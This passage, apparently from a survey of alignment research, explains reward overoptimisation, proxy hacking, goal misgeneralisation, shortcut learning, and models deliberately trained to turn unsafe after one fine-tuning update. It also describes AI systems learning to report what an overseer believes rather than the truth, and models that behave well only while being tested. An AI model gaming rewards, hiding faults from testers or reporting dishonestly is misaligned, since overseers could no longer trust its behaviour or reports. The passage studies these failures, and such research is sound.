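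- requirements: 2 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.05 = 119.8, rounded up to 120

That makes 4,200 examples in all. The developers accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on each of the 120 requirements.

If the model violates a requirement by more than 0.1, the average over 35 examples might still fall within the threshold by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, limits this chance to e^(−2 × 35 × 0.1²), or just under 50%. The test therefore catches such a violation at least half the time. If the model violates more than 5% of requirements this badly, each randomly drawn requirement has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing a violation. The chance that none of the 120 does is at most 0.975^120, or about 4.8%.

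The 95% describes how often the test stops an unacceptable model, not the probability that a model which passed is acceptable. If a company tested 100 unacceptable models, up to about five would be expected to pass. The company also needs new requirements each time it uses the failures to improve the model.

A good model can also fail the test. Suppose every requirement allows an error rate of 20% and the model's true error rate is 10% on each. With only 35 examples per requirement, its measured error rate has a 2% chance of exceeding the limit on any one requirement, so the model passes all 120 only about 9% of the time. With 140 examples per requirement, it passes all of them more than 98% of the time.

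A margin of 0.1 is also far too loose for some requirements. A car allowed to hit 1% of obstacles could hit 10% and still be within the margin. By the same formula, a margin of 0.001 would require 346,574 examples per requirement. The model may also violate up to 5% of requirements by any amount, and these could include the one about pedestrians. Developers would have to test the most serious requirements separately.

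The certificate depends on the test requirements being independent draws from a distribution that represents what the developers want. A company could make the draws independent by having an AI agent write the requirements, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest, and keeping that agent fixed while sampling from it. But no procedure guarantees that the requirements represent the developers' intention. If none of them concerns mail from outside the company, the inbox assistant that learned to keep only colleagues' mail could pass all 120. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements would add little to the test, and the agent that writes them may miss the same cases as the model it tests. A model with evaluation awareness could also meet a requirement during the test and violate it in use.

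Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many requirements are needed for training. Their training method repeatedly raises the weight of whichever requirements the current model violates, then switches at random between the models it has produced. They prove that this mixture meets every training requirement if some single model could meet them all by a margin and each round of training finds a nearly optimal model. Neither condition is certain for a large neural network, and the proof doesn't extend to requirements outside the training set.

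If a model chosen from a finite list of M candidates meets all its training requirements, a textbook argument shows that about ln(M/0.05)/0.05 such requirements are enough for 95% confidence that it violates at most 5% of requirements in general. A model with a billion adjustable values of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so by this formula its developers would need about 220 billion requirements. Even in ordinary learning, bounds of this kind are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalise.

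### How a small average error leads to high regret

The requirements of Aligned-PAC prevent a good average from hiding a serious failure. A good average can also hide problems in a reward model, because one that closely matches people's ratings on average can still be a bad target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this as a distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to ratings of one set of answers, but optimisation then shifts the language model's answers towards those that the reward model overrates.

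An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 97.95% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5, and 2% are excellent, with a true quality of 0.9. The remaining 0.05% look superb but are worthless, with a true quality of 0. The reward model scores the ordinary and excellent answers correctly but gives the worthless ones a 1, so its mean squared error is only 0.0005. The system writes a number of drafts for each question and returns the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*.

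| Drafts per question | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

More drafts help at first, because one is more likely to be excellent. Beyond a point, extra drafts mostly make the system more likely to find worthless answers. With 10,000 drafts, regret is 0.89, and the maximum is 0.9, even though the reward model's error on the original answers hasn't changed.

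Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved general versions of this. In the worst case, the regret of best-of-N grows roughly with √(N × mean squared error). They also found a limit for any method that must rely on the reward model to choose among the model's answers. It depends on *coverage*, which describes how readily the original model produces the answers that a better policy would give. In the example, excellent answers make up 2% of the total, so the coverage coefficient for a policy that gives only those is 1/0.02 = 50. (A higher coefficient means that good answers are harder to find.) For some combinations of reward model and true reward, regret is at least

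¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error)

The minimum here is about 0.04, but it would be 0.25 if only one in 2,000 answers were excellent. It is proportional to the square root of the mean squared error, so halving it requires cutting that error to a quarter.

Best-of-N does much worse than this limit when N is large, but Huang and colleagues describe a more cautious method that comes within a constant factor of it. The method picks a draft at random, weighting each by how far its score exceeds a cutoff. With the settings they recommend, the cutoff in the example is about 0.75. A worthless draft then gets about 1.7 times the weight of an excellent one, but excellent drafts are 40 times as common, so the system returns an excellent answer 96% of the time and a worthless one 4% of the time. Writing more drafts doesn't make this worse. But to choose these settings exactly, developers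 would have to know the coverage and the reward model's error.

Regret is high only if optimisation is strong enough to reach the reward model's errors. With ten drafts, the system in the example returns a worthless answer only 0.5% of the time. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved a similar result for *policy gradient* training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. If a reward model is wrong only about outputs that the initial model almost never produces, those errors barely change the result of a limited period of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer those outputs must be for the guarantee to hold. In a standard case of their formula, each extra unit of training time makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. The proof covers only a very simple model that answers a single prompt.

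Shang and colleagues found that some reward model errors help training. Training can get stuck on a mediocre answer that the model already gives often, so a reward model that wrongly scores this answer low may speed up progress towards better ones. A reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go, whether that error is high or low. But harmful errors also occur in practice. Experimenters have repeatedly seen true quality rise and then fall as they optimise against real reward models.

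A theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022), restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), shows that in most cases developers can't design a proxy that can't be exploited, however hard a system optimises it. A proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward. When a system can vary its policy continuously, as a language model can by adjusting its probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

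Suppose a system can answer in three ways, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 1. If it must pick one of the three, it can never raise the proxy score by switching to a worse answer. But if it can mix them, it might give the first answer 40% of the time and the third 60%, for an average true value of 0.54 and an average proxy score of 0.6. Switching to always giving the second answer raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true value to 0.5. The theorem only proves that some harmful change exists. Whether training makes that change depends on where training starts and how long it runs.

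### Two goals that fit the same training

Even a perfect reward doesn't determine what a model will do outside its training situations. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a lemma about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which studies how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check.

An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it acts optimally in each of them. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. In the lemma, the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal whose pursuit would have very bad results in some other situation. If training may produce any robustly capable agent, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

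The inbox assistant's rule about colleagues illustrates the proof. Only colleagues sent important mail in the training inboxes, so an assistant that follows this rule perfectly earns the maximum reward there. If training may produce any assistant that earns the maximum reward, it may produce this one, which will then delete a client's contract.

The lemma depends almost entirely on the assumption that training doesn't favour some perfectly performing agents over others. In practice, the design of the network, its earlier training and the order of the examples all make some rules much more likely than others. The lemma doesn't give a probability, so it is compatible with the wrong goal appearing in every training run or in one run out of a billion. Only experiments can show which goals training tends to favour.

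A single training inbox with an important message from a client would break the exact tie between the two goals, because the assistant with the rule about colleagues would lose some reward. But one such inbox among a million barely affects the average reward, so training might still settle on the wrong rule. One way to give these rare cases more weight is minimax-regret training, which concentrates on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

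Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an AI that judges whether code is correct and earns a reward when it agrees with a human engineer. Suppose the engineer's judgements are right throughout training. The AI could then learn either to report what is true or to predict what the engineer would conclude, and it would earn the same reward either way. The two strategies give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Correct feedback during training therefore isn't enough to guarantee honesty.

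A stronger result applies if the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of timing bug. An AI that spots such a bug gets more reward by calling the code correct, so every AI that performs optimally in training will be dishonest about these bugs. If the engineer instead mislabels 10% of programs at random, the true answer still matches the label 90% of the time, so it remains the best choice. When the mistakes are predictable, becoming more capable can make an AI less honest, because a weaker one might not have worked out which bugs the engineer misses.

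These results cover training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Developers who could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings might be able to reward honesty directly, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. The results also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may be false of a very advanced system.

### One more training update

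Developers often change a model after testing it, for instance by fine-tuning it for a particular customer. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied whether tests of the original model can predict how the updated one will behave. They start with a list of forbidden input–output pairs, such as a request for a bomb recipe paired with usable instructions. A model is *statically aligned* if it produces none of these pairs. It is *robustly aligned* for a given set of update data if it still produces none after a single training step on that data, whatever the size of the step.

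Researchers have proved that static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no test based only on inputs and outputs can certify robust alignment, even if the tester can try every possible input. This is because two models can behave identically but have different internal values, and training acts on those values.

Two models can give the same output for every input and still behave differently after identical training. Suppose a model's output is w₂ × w₁ × x, where x is the input and w₁ and w₂ are adjustable values. Model P has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, while model Q has w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01. Both return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Each is then trained for one step on a single example, in which an input of 1 should give 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, each value increases by 0.01 times the other value. Both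 of P's values become 1.01, and it returns about 1.02 for an input of 1. Q's values become w₁ = 100.0001 and w₂ = 1.01, and it returns about 101 for the same input.

Large networks have far more of these equivalent settings. Bakman and colleagues showed that one can choose values for a network's last two layers that leave its present behaviour unchanged but make it produce a chosen forbidden output after one update on harmless data. The number of forbidden outputs that can be hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of the network's internal values.

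The proof requires technical conditions that ordinary networks can plausibly meet. For the theorem to matter in practice, we must make a bigger assumption, that something has selected one of the fragile settings. In the proof, the researchers construct that setting on purpose.

They also deliberately trained language models to be fragile. The training rewarded a model for behaving well at first and badly after one update on 32 harmless examples of instructions and answers. The results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, were as follows.

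| Measure | Ordinary model, before → after the update | Fragile model, before → after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Score on private facts the model should not reveal | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |

Mistral 7B, a larger model from another company, gave similar results. The effect depended on the update. Other examples from the same collection worked almost as well on the Llama model, but after an update on maths problems, the model still responded safely to 92.3% of the harmful requests and revealed none of the private facts. When the researchers reduced the step size to a tenth of its original value, they couldn't build a convincing fragile model, because the model already failed many safety tests before the update.

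Unlike the pairs in the proof, the fragile and ordinary language models did not behave identically, so a sufficiently thorough test might have found a difference. Bakman and colleagues answer that someone who wanted to hide the fault could include any known test in the training.

Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary training ever produces such extreme fragility. The ordinary models in the table barely changed after a single update, which suggests that they aren't typically this fragile, but this was a mild test because real fine-tuning involves many updates. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which overfitting a model to ten harmless examples broke its refusals. A company that controls its own updates can test each one on a copy of the model before release, but if it publishes the model's weights, it can't test every update that users might make.

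## Experiments with simulated agents that learn the wrong goal

Researchers have used simple video games to find out which of two equally rewarded goals an agent will learn. They can make an easier goal coincide with the intended one during training, then change the game so that the two goals lead to different behaviour.

### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first such demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing worth points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the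 end of the level.

Raw success rates can hide this failure, because the coin is often in the agent's path anyway. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly corrected for accidental successes by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

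They also trained agents on sets of levels in which some of the coins were in random places. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising it in more levels helped further. The original levels varied a great deal because a program generated each one, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

The agent might have run to the end because it had learned to move right, or because it had learned to head for the wall that stood beside every training coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it got that far, which fits "move right". But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its scores were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference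 to them.

Other games gave similar results. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers intended the agent to seek lines.

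In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

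### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as lacking skill, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as having the wrong goal. They also proposed a general test. Take a path τ that an agent follows in a new environment. Let p_agent(τ) be the probability of that path if the agent were heading for some goal, averaged over the goals it might have. Let p_device(τ) be its probability if the agent were following some rule with no goal behind it, averaged over such rules. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

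p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The researchers tried this on paths they generated in a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally defined what counts as low reward.

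In 2022, Shah and colleagues, who coined the term "goal misgeneralization", added the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise its failure is one of skill. They provisionally took "capable" to mean that a little tuning would make the agent do the task well.

One of their examples came from an existing system that nobody had designed to fail. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost little.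 This illustrates the claim behind two-dimensional robustness, that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal can do worse than one that no longer acts competently.

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even without meeting a new kind of object or partner. In a small grid world, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved as intended. In another grid world, an agent that learned continuously became so good at chopping trees that it cleared the forest. This had never happened while it was less skilled, so its own improvement caused the distribution shift.

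Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples in which it asked a user for two unknown numbers and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

The researchers were least certain about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have wrongly extended a habit of giving informative answers, or its human raters may have preferred such answers in training, in which case the reward was at fault. The researchers had built many of their other examples to fail, and they acknowledged that the collection therefore gives little information about how likely the problem is in practice.

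### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

Adding varied levels works if developers know what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether a training method could find the important levels by itself. They considered a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. (A proxy here is a goal that the agent might learn by mistake. The reward used in training is correct.)

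Let V(π; θ) be the average true reward that an agent with policy π earns on level θ. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a V more than C below the highest possible on that level. For example, when the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns no true reward.

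Suppose C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, that all other levels are non-distinguishing, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward but never quite reaches it, so let ε be how far below the best average it may stop. The researchers' first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and for which

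V(π; training) ≥ best possible V(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible V(deployment) − βC

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the mouse that goes to the corner earns 0 on these instead of a possible 0.9, its training average is 0.009 below the best. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, its average is 0.9 below the best.

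The alternative is minimax-regret training, in which an adversary chooses the mixture of levels where the agent's regret, best possible V(θ) − V(π; θ), is highest on average, while the agent learns to reduce it. The second theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V(deployment) − ε

for any mixture of levels available to the adversary. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε on any mixture, including the one in deployment. The mouse that goes to the corner can't satisfy this condition with a small ε, because the adversary would choose levels with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 0.9.

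Although the two theorems use the same ε, coming within 0.01 of the best average is much easier than coming within 0.01 of the best result on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a policy has nearly minimal worst-case regret if and only if it is nearly optimal under every possible distribution shift among the available levels. The guarantee is thus as strong as the condition it assumes, and the proof does not establish whether real training can meet that condition.

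The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything relevant, because no policy can have zero regret on two levels that look the same but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes how, once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound on regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't be reduced further, even if the agent could still improve on others.

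### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In one environment, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, a version of keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

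They compared three ways of choosing the training levels:

- *Domain randomisation*, the ordinary method, drew fresh levels at random from the training mixture.
- *Prioritised level replay* kept a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on those.
- *ACCEL* did the same but also made small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and kept the altered levels with high regret.

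The two regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible score on each level. The practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved there. An idealised version calculated the true best score. For keys and chests, this meant checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things.

| Environment | Domain randomisation | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Failed until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
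| Cheese on a dish | Succeeded from about 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Failed until about 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with true best scores, but did worse than domain randomisation with estimated ones |

When ACCEL used true best scores, it performed well in all three environments even if only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing, because once it found one such level, it could fill its store with near-copies.

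The agents that failed were still skilled. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing ones they scored highly on the proxy goal, for instance by reaching the corner. Within each environment, the methods used the same kind of network, the same reward and the same number of game steps for learning. They differed only in which levels the agent practised on, and this difference changed the goal it pursued. Earlier researchers had promoted regret-based training as a way to learn faster and stay competent in unfamiliar conditions. Here it corrected a wrong goal, which is direct evidence that a robustness method can fix an alignment failure.

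Regret-based training used more computing because the methods play extra games to estimate regret. A run in either cheese environment took about 80 minutes instead of 40. In the dish environment, longer training with domain randomisation slowly overcame the failure at a share of 0.1%. But at lower shares, domain randomisation still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

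The thresholds are specific to these games. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would not have been enough for domain randomisation in two of the three mazes. In the dish environment, the researchers gave the mouse six copies of the information about the dish's location and only one about the cheese's, to encourage the wrong goal. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal at small shares.

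The researchers also tried training agents on the levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. This method favoured impossible levels, which have low scores but no regret because no agent could do better. In the corner environment, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels, and the agents didn't even learn to do well on ordinary levels.

### Poor estimates of regret

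ACCEL failed in keys and chests because it estimated the best possible score poorly. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the mouse wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest. With one point per chest, its true regret is 2. But its best score so far and its usual score are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary drops the level. In a maze full of chests, luck makes the score vary more, so the estimated regret is higher and the adversary keeps the level, even though the mouse learns nothing new from it. ACCEL can also copy levels, which makes the problem worse.

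Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem worsens in larger environments. Their new estimate identified such levels better, especially when combined with a new way of generating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful about larger systems because they expect more capable AI to make a better adversary, since it could find or invent the rare situations in which an agent with the wrong goal does badly. The adversary would still need some way to estimate how well a better agent would have done.

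### A correct reward and access to rare cases

Developers can use minimax-regret training without knowing the proxy goal in advance, but they must be able to train the agent in distinguishing levels. The main version of ACCEL could alter walls but never moved the cheese out of the corner, so it couldn't prevent the failure when the training mixture had no distinguishing levels. After the researchers let it put the cheese anywhere, it could prevent the failure even with that mixture.

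The reward must also be correct in those rare cases, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. An error there could do more harm under regret-based training than under ordinary training. For example, if a bug gave the mouse a point for touching the dish in one level in 10,000, a mouse that went for the cheese as intended would appear to have high regret on those levels. The adversary would then choose those levels more often, which would train the mouse to touch the dish.

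In another approach, the agent in *CoinRun* continued learning on levels where the coin had been moved, but received no information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. The agent still needed access to the changed levels.

### More training stages and larger models

Demonstrations with single agents don't establish whether a learned goal is a consistent preference or an accident of one test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between objects,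 but they mostly did. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so neither preference can be taken as a general rule. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. Developers who train an agent on a corrected goal may therefore leave part of the old one in place. A simple model could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history, but the agents were small and the mazes measured 8 by 8 squares.

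Tests have found similar-looking failures in larger robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with success rates above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks fell to 0% when the testers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models kept making grasping movements when an irrelevant item had replaced the target. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, such as a new camera angle, and the models tended to ignore their instructions completely.

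A robot arm that closes on the place where a bowl used to be resembles the agent that ran past the coin. However, *LIBERO-PRO* attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences of movements, and under Langosco and colleagues' test a memorised route is a lost skill, not a wrong goal. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) complicates the idea that the skill was lost. Researchers moved a bowl, some cream cheese and a wine bottle to new positions and left the old places empty. They then modified the model's internal processing to strengthen the link between an object's name and its image, and to weaken the instruction's direct effect on movement. The gains depended on how well the model already connected names with objects. The model apparently had some of the skill needed to find the bowl but wasn't using it.

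Researchers can separate skill from behaviour more cleanly in language models, because they can ask the same question in two settings. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model always answered as Alice. Training on B had the reverse effect, and the pattern also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters.

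The researchers deliberately put both characters into the model, so the experiment shows that reward can select between existing behaviours, but not that ordinary training creates them. In their mathematical analysis of an idealised mixture, when two behaviours earn equally high reward, training increases the relative advantage of whichever was more common at the start. An early bias towards the wrong goal could then grow even though the reward never favours it.

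In another version, the questions were dated from 2024 to 2027. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's results for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 did not improve its results for 2027. Developers could overcome this model's underperformance by putting false dates on its training questions. This would be much harder if a model recognised the year from events that happened after its training, because developers could not generate those cases in advance.

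## Experiments on unreliable predictions by classifiers and question-answering models

When researchers moved the coin or the cheese, they could tell what an agent had learned by watching where it went. A classifier gives them less evidence because it only outputs a label. A wrong label may be a simple error caused, for instance, by a blurred picture or too few training examples. But the model may also have learned a rule its developers didn't intend, or its training may have rewarded the wrong answer. A single mistake rarely shows which of these happened, so researchers look at how the mistakes change when they retrain the model, alter the input or score the answers differently.

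### Shortcuts in the training data

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training data, and on test data from the same source, but isn't the rule the developers intended. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described this problem in 2020 as *shortcut learning*. They pointed out that many rules can pass the usual tests, but only some match the intended solution.

In 2019, researchers reported that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In a clinic, the network would have to judge a lesion before any doctor had marked it.

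More photographs of the same kind would not have fixed this network. The doctors may have known things about the patients that photographs could not show, so the ink carried real information, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because the best score on the training data requires the wrong rule.

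They argued that many failures instead come from *underspecification*. The picture often contains everything needed for the right answer, so the intended rule and the shortcut score equally well, and training settles on one of them arbitrarily. If the data force a model to use the ink, every retrained copy should make much the same mistakes, whereas under underspecification, copies with equal test scores should go wrong in different ways.

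### Fifty models with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random choices made at the start of training. They then tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on badly corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

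| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much. A developer who trained the model once could easily have ended up with 17% or 22% accuracy on pixelated photographs. A copy's score on ordinary photographs had little or no relation to its score on corrupted ones, so the developer could not have used the ordinary test to predict this.

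Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not most of the drop in accuracy. All 50 copies did far worse on pixelated pictures, and the fall from 76% to 20% is much larger than any difference between them. Some of that shared loss may be plain error, since heavy pixelation destroys detail, and some may come from a shortcut that every copy learned.

Medical models showed a similar effect. The researchers made ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values, this time in the last stage of training. The versions differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that had checked a model's calibration on its old cameras therefore could not rely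 on that check after buying a new type.

The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which the wording settles the answer but a stereotype about jobs might interfere, and measured how closely each version's gender bias for an occupation followed the real share of women in it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with nearly the same score relied on gender as a shortcut to quite different degrees.

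Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous training assumed that training may return any rule that fits the data. In these experiments, ordinary training did return different rules from one run to the next, although none of the rules amounts to a goal. The results also suggest comparing retrained copies of a model as a practical check. If the copies disagree about an input, the training data probably didn't determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every copy may have learned to rely on the same unintended cue, such as the ink.

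### Patterns that people don't use

A faint pattern laid over a picture of a dog can make a classifier label it a cat, a mistake no person would make. Many researchers treated errors on such adversarial examples as defects in the network, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to the data. They argued that ordinary pictures contain *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people and can be reversed by a tiny alteration.

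An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose the outline of an animal identifies it correctly 90% of the time. Suppose also that each picture contains 10,000 independent faint signals. Each averages +0.02 for a cat and −0.02 for a dog, with random variation of about 1, so a single signal is almost no help in identifying the animal. But the average of all the signals varies by only 0.01, and its sign identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. A classifier trained for the highest accuracy will rely heavily on this average. An attacker who shifts every signal by 0.04 toward the other animal, far too little to notice, can reverse the average's sign and reduce its accuracy to 2.3% without changing the outline.

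Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained classifier classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". In one version they picked the new labels at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label, and in another the visible animal pointed to the wrong label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts that new classifiers trained on either version still learned something that worked on unaltered pictures. They can only have learned it from patterns in the alterations, because what a person would see in the training pictures was useless or misleading.

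By this account, the altered image of a dog contains features that were good predictors of "cat" in training. The classifier is accurately following a rule that its developers never intended. Ilyas and colleagues describe a "misalignment" between the kind of robustness that people specify and the geometry of the data.

Later work has disputed how widely the explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful features. Experimenters extract them with models trained on labelled pictures, so the patterns might only be useful to other models trained in the same way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some attacks don't use these patterns, which the model learned from the data, but instead exploit *adversarial bugs*, accidental blind spots specific to one set of trained weights.

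### Robust classifiers and human judgement

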